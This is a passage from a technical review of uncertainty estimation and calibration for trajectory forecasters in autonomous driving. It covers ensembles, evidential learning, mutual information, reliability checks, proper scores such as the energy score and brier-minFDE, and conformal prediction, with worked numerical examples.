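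Forecasters can become more confident in unfamiliar scenes. Itkina and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Interpretable Self-Aware Neural Networks for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, trained a forecaster called CoverNet on nuScenes vehicles that had moved less than 10 metres in the observed second, then tested it on faster ones. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 2 to 34 percentage points. In random pairs of one slow and one fast vehicle, CoverNet was more confident about the fast one 76% of the time.

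### Comparing models that fit the same data

Many different sets of network weights can fit the same training recordings about equally well. The resulting models tend to agree about scenes that resemble the recordings, but they may disagree about others. A Bayesian forecast therefore averages over the possible weights W:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W) p(W | D) dW,

where y is the future trajectory, x is the input, D is the training data, and p(W | D) is the plausibility of each set of weights given that data. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so developers replace it with the average of M models, (1/M) × Σₘ p(y | x, Wₘ).

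The spread of a forecast over several outcomes can be measured by its entropy, H = −Σ p ln p. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and ln 2, or 0.693, when two are equally likely. The entropy of the averaged forecast has two parts:

total uncertainty = average entropy of the models' forecasts + mutual information.

The average entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even if one knows which model is right. The mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is right. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, describes the split as standard. For two models forecasting whether a car will turn left or right, it gives:

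| Model 1, left/right | Model 2, left/right | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 90/10 | 90/10 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The average forecast is 50/50 in the first row because both models predict an even split among drivers. It is also 50/50 in the second row, but there each model gives a different outcome a 90% probability, so each forecast has an entropy of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325. In the third row, the epistemic uncertainty is zero because the models agree, and it would still be zero if both were wrong.

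The covariance split from the first section can miss disagreements between models. Suppose one model predicts that half the cars at a crossroads will end up 20 metres to the left and half 20 metres to the right, while another predicts that all will go straight on. Both forecasts average zero metres to the side, so the epistemic variance in that direction is zero, but the mutual information is 0.693, the highest possible for two models. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) makes this point in favour of the entropy split, which depends on the full shape of each forecast.

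### Ensembles, dropout and distances between features

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starting weights. Developers run all of them on each scene and measure how much they disagree. Memory and computation grow with the number of networks. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that the demands of training usually limit ensembles to between five and ten members.

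Dropout needs only one network. During training, the program switches off some of the network's units at random at each step. If developers leave dropout on while the car drives, each pass uses a slightly different network, and the program can measure disagreement by comparing the predictions from different passes. Using one network saves memory, but the program must run it many times for each forecast.

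Single-pass methods measure how far a scene is from the training data. The input to a network's last layer is a list of numbers, called features, that represents the scene. Developers can fit Gaussian distributions to the features of familiar scenes and treat a new scene as unfamiliar if its features fall where the density is low. Two related methods are DUQ, which measures the distance to the centre of each class, and SNGP, which gives the network a final layer whose variance grows with distance from the training data.

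*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via a Single Inference from a Single Model* (Suk and Kim, 2025) compares the three approaches in the CARLA driving simulator, with a downtown map as the familiar setting and a motorway map as the unfamiliar one. The detection figures below give the chance that a random unfamiliar case has a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 50%.

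| Method | Parameters | Time for ten vehicles | Detection from speed forecasts | Detection from heading forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 16 passes | 4.4 million | 735 ms | 49% | 55% |
| Ensemble of eight | 35.1 million | 111 ms | 98% | 97% |
| Feature density, one pass | 4.4 million | 34 ms | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Only the single-pass method was fast enough to run 20 times a second, the minimum rate that Suk and Kim recommend. Shrinking the ensemble would save time but weaken detection. In Suk and Kim's tests, detection from speed forecasts fell from 98% with eight members to 76% with four.

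However, the motorway test was probably easy, because the two maps have different speed limits and a simple check of vehicle speeds might have separated many of the cases. A network's features can also omit whatever makes a scene unusual. If predicting the training scenes never required detecting snow, the network might give a snowy junction almost the same features as a dry one, and the density would be high despite the snow.

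### Learning how much evidence there is

Evidential learning trains one network to output both a forecast and the amount of evidence behind it. Marvi, Rist and colleagues (2025), in *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction*, apply it to HiVT, an existing forecaster. For each coordinate of each future position, their network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which define a distribution over possible forecasts:

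- The position is normally distributed with an unknown mean μ and variance σ².
- The mean μ is normally distributed around γ, with variance σ²/ν.
- The variance σ² follows an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters α and β.

The number ν acts like a count of earlier observations, so a larger ν makes the centre of the forecast more certain. The two kinds of uncertainty are then

aleatoric = β / (α − 1) and epistemic = β / ((α − 1)ν).

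The network also outputs an evidence count for each of the K modes. Its uncertainty about the mode probabilities is K divided by the total count. With six modes, the uncertainty is 1 if each mode has a count of 1, and 0.1 if the counts add up to 60.

The evidential version makes a forecast in 5.6 milliseconds, which Marvi and colleagues describe as almost nine times faster than the sampling methods. On Argoverse 2, it also had a lower miss rate than their ensemble, 29% compared with 31%.

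The split between the two uncertainties is less reliable than the formulas suggest. The main training loss depends on how well the final distribution matches the recorded position, and different splits can produce the same distribution. With α = 3, for example:

| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.0 m² | 1.0 m² | 2.0 m² |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.6 m² | 0.4 m² | 2.0 m² |

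Both rows give the same main loss for every recording, so no amount of data can show which is right. The choice between them depends on extra terms that penalize high evidence values when the network's error is large. Suk and Kim relay similar criticism and call the method a heuristic.

Marvi and colleagues' final score for each agent adds the two parts, so it cannot distinguish unfamiliar scenes from ambiguous ones. In one of their high-uncertainty examples, a car is close to a pedestrian and may or may not yield. Their example of high error mostly shows cars driving fast and straight, where small errors in predicted speed add up.

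A single warning score does not show engineers what is unfamiliar about a scene. Itkina and Kochenderfer's 2022 method addresses this by keeping separate evidence counts for the agent's past motion, the road layout and the surrounding traffic. Their network chooses among 64 fixed trajectories and calculates each count from the density of the scene's features in the training data. In one test scene, an unusually fast car had almost no evidence for its motion, but the traffic around it looked familiar.

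Itkina and Kochenderfer tested detection on the fast vehicles described above and on roundabouts. For the roundabout test, they trained on Singapore scenes without roundabouts and treated Boston scenes with roundabouts as unfamiliar.

| Method | Detection of fast vehicles | Detection of roundabout scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 69% | 55% |
| Ensemble of ten | 91% | 55% |
| One evidence count | 92% | 76% |
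| Three evidence counts | 96% | 84% |

Doubling the size of the ensemble helped greatly with fast vehicles but not with roundabouts. In the roundabout test, the ensemble's disagreement was a worse signal than its average confidence, which scored 78% to 79% on the same measure. The test also involves a change in driving side, since people drive on the left in Singapore and on the right in Boston. Some of the Boston scenes contain ordinary straight roads, which makes detection harder for every method.

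### An ensemble test on nuScenes

These evidential and single-pass methods require changes to the forecaster or its training. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2024), in *Stochasticity in Motion*, wanted a method that works with existing forecasters, including those that don't choose from a fixed list. They used three, called LAformer, PGP and LaPred, and calculated the entropy split from the endpoints of their trajectories:

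1. Each of the three members of an ensemble forecasts the scene.
2. The program fits a Gaussian mixture to each member's endpoints, or uses the member's own mixture if it outputs one.
3. It draws the same number of random endpoints from each mixture.
4. For the aleatoric part, it calculates −log of the density that each member gives to its own endpoints, and averages the results.
5. For the total, it pools all the endpoints, calculates −log of the members' average density at each one, and averages again.
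6. It subtracts the aleatoric part from the total to get the epistemic part.

Step 3 uses random draws to approximate the entropy of the Gaussian mixture (a Monte Carlo approximation) because that entropy has no exact formula. With three members, the epistemic part cannot exceed ln 3, or about 1.1. It reaches that limit once the three forecasts no longer overlap, and stays there whether they are 10 metres apart or 100.

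Distelzweig and colleagues checked whether high uncertainty goes with large errors by calculating the correlation between total uncertainty and minADE with K = 5 on nuScenes. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Forecaster | Single model | Dropout, three versions | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| LAformer | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
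| LaPred | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| One of each | – | – | 0.38 |

Each ensemble did better than a single copy of the same forecaster, though the comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers selected the five trajectories differently for ensembles and single models. In the mixed ensemble, the aleatoric part alone had a correlation of 0.36 and the epistemic part alone had 0.28. Adding the epistemic part to the aleatoric part raised the correlation by only 0.02. An alternative score from Robust Imitative Planning, covered in the section on planners, had correlations of 0.04 to 0.17.

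A correlation of 0.38 means that total uncertainty accounts for about 14% of the variation in error (0.38²). If both quantities were normally distributed, the most uncertain tenth of forecasts would contain about 26% of the worst tenth, compared with 10% by chance. With a correlation of 0.15, the share would be 15%. These figures are rough because real errors are more skewed than a normal distribution. Still, they suggest that most of the worst forecasts would not trigger a warning.

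Such a weak signal can still help engineers decide which recordings to train on, because a wrong choice does little harm. Marvi and colleagues trained their forecaster on half of Argoverse 2, then added another quarter of the dataset and continued training. The miss rate was 30% when they chose the extra scenes at random and 28% when they chose those with the highest uncertainty. Training on the full dataset gave 29%, although the training schedules differed.

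Distelzweig and colleagues then created unfamiliar inputs by corrupting the nuScenes data in four ways, alone and in combination:

- reversing the past track of the vehicle being forecast
- shuffling that track at random
- setting half of every vehicle's past track to zero
- deleting three-quarters of the lanes.

Every corruption increased the forecasting error, but the mixed ensemble's error always rose less than the single models'. The correlation between uncertainty and error mostly fell, so the uncertainty score became less informative when it was most needed. The correlation was still higher for the mixed ensemble than for the single models in every comparison.

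Epistemic uncertainty was the best sign that an input had been corrupted. For every corruption except the half-blank tracks, its median was above the upper quartile for the original data. An alarm set at that quartile would therefore detect more than half of the scenes with those corruptions, but it would also go off in a quarter of ordinary scenes. If one scene in 100 were corrupted in one of those ways, 10,000 scenes would produce 50 to 100 correct warnings and about 2,475 false ones.

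The corruptions were also synthetic imitations of perception failures. A simple check might catch some of them without estimating uncertainty. For instance, a shuffled track can make a car appear to jump back and forth. At a snowy junction or an unfamiliar roundabout, every track and lane may look plausible, so success on corrupted data does not show that an ensemble would recognise these situations.

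### Handing over the most uncertain cases

A correlation describes the average relationship between uncertainty and error. A retention curve shows more directly how the error changes if the forecaster can pass its most uncertain cases to a person or another system. To plot the curve, the evaluator sorts the cases by uncertainty, hands over the most uncertain ones first, counts their error as zero, and calculates the mean error over all cases at each step.

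If four forecasts have errors of 1, 1, 2 and 8 metres, a good uncertainty score ranks the one with the 8-metre error as the most uncertain.

| Cases handed over | Mean error, good score | Mean error, bad score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 m | 3.0 m |
| 1 | 1.0 m | 2.5 m |
| 2 | 0.5 m | 2.25 m |
| 3 | 0.25 m | 2.0 m |
| 4 | 0 m | 0 m |

The area under the curve, which summarises the result, is about 0.81 for the good score and 2.06 for the bad one. Handing over cases at random would give an average of 1.5, half the original mean error. Shifts, a 2021 benchmark for testing models under real distribution shifts, used this area as a score and included a vehicle-forecasting task with data from Yandex.

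Marvi and colleagues later used the same measure on Argoverse 2. The last column below divides each area by half of the method's minADE, so a value of 1 would mean that the method's uncertainty score ranked cases no better than chance.

| Method | minADE | Area under the curve | Area relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT's own spread | 1.06 m | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Separate network trained to predict errors | 1.06 m | 0.39 | 0.74 |
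| Dropout | 1.06 m | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble | 0.91 m | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Evidential | 0.83 m | 0.32 | 0.77 |

The evidential method had the smallest area, but mainly because its forecasts were more accurate. Relative to each method's own error, HiVT's ordinary spread ranked the cases best, although it estimates only aleatoric uncertainty. When the error included all the trajectories, weighted by their probabilities, the ensemble was slightly ahead and HiVT was near the bottom, with all the ratios between 0.74 and 0.78. On Argoverse 1, the areas for minADE were almost identical, at 0.23 to 0.25.

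All of these methods therefore identified some of the bad forecasts, and none was clearly better than the rest. A retention curve also doesn't test whether a forecaster can recognise unfamiliar situations in particular, because handing over an ambiguous but familiar junction reduces the error too. (Conformal prediction, covered in the next section, likewise deals with total uncertainty and does not separate the two kinds.)

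### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

Wimmer and colleagues object that mutual information measures conflict between models, while epistemic uncertainty is supposed to mean a lack of knowledge. Suppose a forecaster has no information about a junction, so it treats every probability of a left turn from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Its total uncertainty is 0.693, of which 0.5 counts as aleatoric and 0.193 as epistemic. A second forecaster has information that the junction leads into a one-way street, so all drivers turn the same way, but it has no information about which way. Its epistemic uncertainty is 0.693, much higher than the first forecaster's, even though it has more information.

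Wimmer and colleagues also question whether epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. A forecaster with no data should have the highest possible total and epistemic uncertainty. If those two maximums are equal, subtracting one from the other leaves no aleatoric uncertainty, even at a junction where drivers really do go different ways. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty gives, at best, a lower limit for the true aleatoric uncertainty.

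They found related problems in experiments with image classifiers. When they shrank the images to 3 by 3 pixels, accuracy fell sharply, but the epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble of ten networks stayed very low. When they trained the ensemble on only a small part of one dataset, much of the uncertainty was measured as aleatoric but disappeared as they added data, which aleatoric uncertainty should not do.

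Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, defends mutual information, citing its strong results in practice. Mutual information is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the outcome from learning the right model parameters, so it is useful for deciding where more data would help. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) also keeps the measure because it is widely used and works well, while accepting that it has drawbacks. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026), however, proves that mutual information is inconsistent with the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can reduce.

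One alternative, from *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), uses the variance of each outcome's probability. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts this measure on the grounds that it avoids the problems Wimmer and colleagues identified. It avoids one of them, because the epistemic score no longer changes when all the models' probabilities shift by the same amount. But in the junction example, the forecaster with no information has an epistemic variance of 0.083 and the one with information about the one-way street has 0.25, so conflict still scores higher than ignorance.

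*An Isotropic Approach* also cites a 2025 study by Tomov and colleagues in which existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty became almost random once the data contained substantial aleatoric uncertainty. This is a particular concern for trajectory forecasting because drivers often have a real choice about what to do next. In a warning system, high mutual information is still useful evidence that the models disagree, but low mutual information is much weaker evidence that the situation is familiar.

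### When all the models are wrong together

Ensemble members usually learn from the same recordings, so they can share the same gaps. The models' distance from the truth can be split into two parts, only one of which is disagreement:

average divergence of the models from the truth = mutual information + divergence of their average forecast from the truth.

Divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose both models give a left turn a probability of 90%, but only 10% of drivers turn left. The mutual information is zero because the models agree, and the second term is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or about 1.76. Comparing the models with each other can reveal only the mutual information.

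In Itkina and Kochenderfer's test, an ensemble of ten members detected roundabout scenes no better than an ensemble of five. A gap in the training data shared by all the members would explain this. Combining different kinds of forecaster, as Distelzweig and colleagues did, may reduce shared mistakes caused by network design, but it cannot make up for examples missing from all the forecasters' training data.

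Disagreement between models may be harder to detect when the networks are larger. Kirsch shows a similar effect with ensembles of ensembles. If single models' forecasts have a standard deviation of 4 metres, averages of 64 such models have a standard deviation of only 4/√64 = 0.5 metres, although no individual model has learned anything new. Kirsch suggests that a wide network may similarly average over many internal parts. In experiments on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less, while their accuracy stayed about the same.

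The signal shrank in wider networks in that experiment, but they were still slightly better at ranking unfamiliar images above familiar ones. A larger forecaster might never reach an alarm threshold chosen for a small one, so developers would need to set the threshold again after each change of model. Kirsch also recovered some of the hidden disagreement by splitting large networks into different sub-models.

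Another approach doesn't rely on disagreement at all. A second after making a forecast, the car can compare its first second with what the agent did. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, monitor these errors with a version of CUSUM, a standard method of detecting a lasting change. In a simple form, it keeps a running total,

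Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k),

where eₜ is the latest error and k is slightly above the usual one. Suppose errors are normally 0.5 metres, k is 0.8 metres, and the alarm goes off when the total reaches 2 metres. A single error of 2 metres raises the total to 1.2, which then falls back to zero after four normal forecasts. If every error rises to 1.2 metres, the total grows by 0.4 each time and the alarm goes off at the fifth forecast.

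One fixed value of k is not enough in practice. Guo and Su found that errors often cluster around a low level and a high level, depending on the driving context, so a fixed threshold could set off the alarm at a busy but familiar junction. Their method estimates which level currently applies and adjusts the threshold, which reduced both false alarms and detection delays on large trajectory datasets.

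Monitoring can catch a mistake that every member of an ensemble shares, but only after some forecasts have gone wrong. At the snowy junction, the first warning might come when a car slides past its predicted stopping point, which would be too late if the ego vehicle had to avoid that car.

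## How can stated probabilities be checked and corrected?

The uncertainty scores in the last section can rank forecasts, but a good ranking does not show that the stated probabilities are right. Researchers call a forecaster calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For modes, this means that left turns given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. For spatial regions, it means that agents end up inside their 90% regions about 90% of the time.

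### A reliability check

To check calibration, an evaluator groups modes by their stated probability and counts how many came true. Suppose the counts are:

| Stated probability | Modes | Came true | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 38 | 19% |
| 50% | 120 | 60 | 50% |
| 90% | 150 | 117 | 78% |

If the forecaster were calibrated, about 20 modes in the first row would come true, with a standard error of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 4.2. The actual count of 38 is more than four standard errors higher, so chance is an unlikely explanation if the cases are independent. A planner that used the stated 10% would underestimate the risk by almost half. In the third row, the stated probability is too high. The two errors together are typical of an overconfident forecaster, whose probabilities are too close to 0 and 1. The expected calibration error is the average gap between stated probability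 and observed frequency, weighted by the number of modes in each row. Here it is (200 × 9 + 120 × 0 + 150 × 12) / 470, or 7.7 percentage points.

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against stated probability. According to *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026), one diagram is enough to check the probability given to the most likely outcome, but checking every class takes one diagram per class. A forecaster can pass the first check and still give left turns a 5% probability when 15% of drivers turn left.

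With trajectories, the evaluator also has to decide when a mode counts as correct. If the closest trajectory always counts, exactly one mode is correct every time, even when it ends 20 metres from the agent. If a trajectory must end within 2 metres of the agent, sometimes no mode is correct, so probabilities that add up to 100% will tend to look too high. The same forecaster can therefore look calibrated under the first rule and overconfident under the second.

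A forecaster can also be calibrated without any skill. If 30% of drivers at a junction turn left, a forecaster that gives every car a 30% chance of turning left is perfectly calibrated there, even if it ignores that a car is slowing down in the turning lane. Evaluators therefore also use scores that reward informative probabilities.

### Scores that use the probabilities

Negative log-likelihood, introduced earlier as a training loss for mixtures, also works as a test score, where lower is better. Hetzel, Turacan and colleagues (2026), in *DD-MDN*, describe it as strictly proper, meaning that only the true distribution gives the best expected score. If 30% of drivers turn left and the forecaster gives a left turn probability q, the expected score is −0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q). This is 0.61 for q = 0.3, 0.69 for q = 0.5 and 0.76 for q = 0.1.

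The score needs a probability density at the agent's recorded position, so it can't be applied to a plain list of six trajectories. It is also very sensitive to a few large errors outside a narrow predicted spread.

The energy score avoids both problems because it uses distances. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast and s is the recorded position, then

energy score = E‖X − s‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖,

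where E means the average over draws. The first term is the average distance from the truth. The second gives credit for spread, without which a forecaster would do best to concentrate on a single point. At the T-junction from earlier, half the cars end up on the left and half on the right, 40 metres apart. The scores, in metres, are:

| Stated probability of left | Score if the car turns left | Score if it turns right | Average |
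|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 32.4 | 16.4 |
| 100% | 0 | 40 | 20 |

Predicting only the midpoint would also score 20. Stating the true probabilities gives the lowest average score, and the penalty for a wrong probability grows with the distance between the two outcomes.

Argoverse 2 ranks entries by brier-minFDE, which adds a penalty for low confidence to minFDE:

brier-minFDE = minFDE + (1 − π*)²,

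where π* is the probability of the trajectory with the smallest endpoint error. The penalty is at most 1, so it can never count for more than one metre of error. Suppose two forecasters both predict a car's left turn:

| Forecaster | minFDE | Probability of that trajectory | Penalty | brier-minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 m | 1% | 0.98 | 2.18 |
| B | 1.70 m | 30% | 0.49 | 2.19 |

A has the slightly better score, although a planner might ignore a turn with a stated probability of 1% and prepare for one at 30%. Raising the probability from 1% to 10% improves the score by only 0.17, the same as moving the predicted endpoint 17 centimetres closer to the true one.

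A model can also lower its average penalty by exaggerating the differences between its probabilities. Suppose three modes have true probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Stating these gives an average penalty of 0.400, but stating 61%, 35% and 4% gives about 0.387. The full Brier score, from which the measure takes its name, prevents this by adding the squared probabilities of the modes that didn't happen. The problem doesn't arise with only two modes, since each probability determines the other.

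On the December 2022 leaderboard that Wilson and colleagues reproduce, the penalties range from 0.53 to 0.65. Giving all six trajectories the same probability would give a penalty of (5/6)², or 0.69, so the entries' probabilities improved their scores by only 0.04 to 0.16. Even so, BANet ranked above the GANet ensemble, which had the same minFDE, because BANet's penalty was 0.56 and the ensemble's was 0.62.

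Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026), in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, argue that none of the usual benchmark scores tests the whole predicted distribution. They propose training forecasters with negative log-likelihood and choosing the K trajectories afterwards. For minFDE, their program draws many endpoints from the forecast and moves K points until the average distance from a drawn endpoint to the nearest of the K points is as small as possible. These points should score well on real recordings if the distribution is accurate. The procedure improved MTR's scores, but with QCNet it revealed a mismatch between the predicted distribution and the recordings. Their own model, DONUT-NLL, had the best results on all of Waymo's motion prediction measures.

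### Why the miss rate and calibration can disagree

Miss rate counts a hit the same whatever probability the forecaster gave it, so a forecaster can have a miss rate of zero and still be badly calibrated. Hetzel and colleagues argue that pedestrian trajectory forecasters developed to make the best of K guesses accurate are prone to poor calibration, and that most of them don't output probabilities.

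The reverse can happen when a forecaster correctly predicts a wide spread. If a car's position along a motorway after eight seconds has a standard deviation of 10 metres, and the forecaster predicts exactly that, the forecaster's regions are calibrated. But six trajectories with a 2-metre limit can cover at most 24 metres of road, so the forecaster will often miss.

*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* compares two versions of X-TRACK with cVMDx, a diffusion forecaster, on highD, a dataset of drone recordings from German motorways. X-TRACK forecasts a vehicle's acceleration and turning rate and calculates its positions from them. The forecasts cover five seconds. Calibration error here is the average gap between the stated and actual coverage of the predicted regions.

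| Forecaster | Miss rate, 2 m limit | Calibration error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-TRACK, ensemble | 1% | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| X-TRACK, dropout | 2% | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| cVMDx | 31% | 0.10 | 11.32 |

cVMDx had the best calibration error and by far the most misses. Its very high negative log-likelihood suggests that some vehicles ended up far outside its predicted spread, which an average over coverage levels can hide. The miss rates for X-TRACK are unusually low partly because they count the best of 80 sampled trajectories.

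### Temperature scaling and variance adjustment

*Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* distinguishes calibration during training from post-hoc calibration, which leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts its outputs using held-out data.

According to this 2026 paper on forecasting lane changes, both approaches are meant to shrink the gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency.

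Temperature scaling is the simplest post-hoc method. It raises each mode's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

πₖ′ = πₖ^(1/T) / Σⱼ πⱼ^(1/T).

A temperature T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. With T = 2, probabilities of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out recordings. With two modes, a T of about 1.5 would turn the stated 10% in the reliability check into the observed 19%. The trajectories and their order stay the same, so minFDE and the miss rate don't change.

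Developers can correct predicted spatial regions by multiplying every predicted variance by the same factor. If the forecaster predicts a standard deviation of 1 metre and the errors have a standard deviation of 2 metres, the factor is 4. If the errors instead have a standard deviation of 1 metre in half the cases and 3 metres in the other half, the best single factor is (1 + 9) / 2 = 5. The corrected standard deviation is then about 2.2 metres everywhere, which is too large for the first half and too small for the second. Wang and colleagues describe a similar pattern in current forecasters, which often overstate uncertainty in familiar scenes and understate it in new ones.

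In *CCTR* (2024), Cao, Chen and colleagues scaled each forecast separately. They added a term to the training loss that penalises any gap between the predicted variance and the squared error. They then trained a small network to choose each forecast's scaling factor from the map, the agents' speeds and accelerations, and nearby traffic. About 13% of the factors were below one, so the network narrowed some forecasts but widened most.

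Cao and colleagues reduced the calibration error of a forecaster called ED-LSTM on Argoverse 1 from 0.157 to 0.134, while a single temperature reduced it only to 0.154. They also sorted forecasts into ten groups by predicted variance. The correlation between a group's variance and its average error rose from −0.01 to 0.95, although averages over groups correlate much more strongly than individual forecasts do. With one of the two planners they tested, the planned path came 46% closer to the recorded human path, though this distance is not in itself a measure of safety.

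Cao and colleagues conclude that the original forecasters were mostly overconfident, with about 14% of individual predictions underconfident. However, the formula in their paper could make even a perfectly calibrated forecaster appear overconfident. At each level p, it counts a case only if both coordinates of the recorded position lie below the forecast's p-quantiles. If the errors in the two coordinates are independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster meets this condition with probability p², such as 25% at the 50% level. Its average gap would be 0.17 and its largest 0.25, while the measured gaps were about 0.15 and 0.22. Unless their program differed from the formula, the measured gaps are poor evidence of overconfidence, and the fall from 0.157 to 0.134 is hard to interpret. The planning result does not depend on the formula.

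### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a region with a guaranteed coverage rate, without assuming that the forecaster's probabilities are right. For a single predicted endpoint and a target of 90%, the common "split" version works as follows:

1. Developers set aside 99 recordings that they did not use for training.
2. They run the forecaster on each one and measure the endpoint error.
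3. They sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
4. They take the 90th smallest, say 6.2 metres, as the radius.
5. For each new forecast, the program draws a circle of that radius around the predicted endpoint.

The new forecast's error makes 100 errors in all. If every ordering of them is equally likely, the new error has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and so of being no larger than the radius. In general, for n held-out errors and a permitted failure rate δ, developers use the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. The guarantee is

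P(new error ≤ radius) ≥ 1 − δ.

Exchangeability means that every ordering of the errors is equally likely. The guarantee needs no other assumption about them, so it holds even for a very inaccurate forecaster, although the circle will be larger.

The 90% coverage is an average over possible sets of held-out recordings. With 99 errors per set, coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) measures this variation on nuScenes, using sets of 1,000 held-out errors and a forecaster that assumes constant velocity and heading. Coverage averaged 90.1%, but only 55% of the sets gave at least 90%. Choosing a slightly higher-ranked error gave at least 90% coverage in essentially every trial, but increased the radius from 24.0 to 26.8 metres.

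Even the smaller circle covers about 1,800 square metres, enough to block most junctions. The guarantee is valid, but the forecaster is too inaccurate for the region to be much use to a planner.

Better forecasts give smaller regions. In the highD study, the program divides each error by the predicted spread before ranking it, so the region is an ellipse that is larger where the predicted spread is larger. On 685 held-out scenes with a 95% target, the ensemble version of X-TRACK had 95.4% coverage and an average region width of 2.11 metres. The dropout version had 95.7% coverage and an average width of 2.61 metres. These widths are averages over the whole five seconds, and motorway driving is easier to forecast than city driving.

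The study is less clear about how much the correction improved coverage. In one table, the ensemble's 95% region contains 62% of the recorded positions before correction, but according to the text, coverage was above the stated level at most lower levels. These can't both be right, because a larger region contains at least as many of the recorded positions as a smaller one inside it.

Developers must also decide whether the guarantee applies to each moment or to the whole path. The highD regions are guaranteed separately at each time step, so a vehicle can leave at least one of them in more than 5% of cases. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes a simple remedy that divides the permitted failure rate among the steps. With 12 steps and a 10% limit for the whole path, each step may fail only 0.83% of the time. That requires at least 119 held-out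 trajectories, so the 99 in the example would not be enough. The paper itself uses a tighter method that gives each trajectory a single score, with weights for the time steps.

### Lower coverage in a dangerous subgroup

Like an overall miss rate, the guarantee is an average, so it can hide failures in a small group. Suppose one in twenty cars turns across the ego vehicle's path and the rest go straight. If the regions contain 92% of the cars that go straight but only 52% of those that turn, overall coverage still meets the 90% target.

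The nuScenes study examines a related case, calibrating on cars that go straight and testing on cars that turn. Coverage fell to 66.9% because the 90th-percentile error was 29.7 metres for turning cars and 20.2 metres for cars going straight. Calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore made almost no difference, but that result is probably specific to a constant-velocity forecaster, which has learned nothing about either city.

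Developers can restore coverage by assuming a limit on how much the errors may change. Adding 8 metres to an already cautious radius gave a radius of 31.1 metres, which covered 91.8% of turning cars. Other versions had radii of 30 to 37 metres. In every version, developers have to choose the limit in advance, and the guarantee fails if the errors change by more than that.

Developers can calibrate forecasts separately for each kind of scene if the kind is known when the forecast is made. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this for GameFormer, a forecaster that models interactions between agents, with an eight-second horizon on nuPlan. The method measures errors along and across the lane and accounts for how errors at successive time steps depend on each other. Coverage below means that, for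 at least one predicted trajectory, the region contains the recorded path at every step.

| Scenario | Coverage, 80% target | Area | Coverage, 90% target | Area | Coverage, 95% target | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 91.1% | 29 m² | 96.9% | 96 m² | 99.0% | 529 m² |
| Roundabout | 84.8% | 41 m² | 92.8% | 118 m² | 96.5% | 390 m² |
| Lane change | 82.7% | 69 m² | 88.3% | 233 m² | 93.7% | 657 m² |
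| Intersection | 83.0% | 303 m² | 91.6% | 691 m² | 95.8% | 1,313 m² |

Coverage was close to or above the target in every group, though lane changes fell slightly short at 90% and 95%. The areas of the predicted regions varied much more. At the 90% target, the average region at an intersection was seven times as large as in normal driving, about the size of a circle with a 15-metre radius. The "roundabout" group consists of nuPlan's pick-up and drop-off scenes, so its results may not apply to roundabouts. Shu and colleagues report no comparison with a single calibration shared by all groups, so their results don't show how much calibrating each group separately helped.

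Dividing the data into groups also leaves fewer errors for each. A finite radius needs at least 9 held-out errors for a 90% target, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%, so the rarest dangerous scenes are the hardest to cover when the target is high. Cases within a group also differ, so a calibration for all intersections can still fail for cyclists who turn left there.

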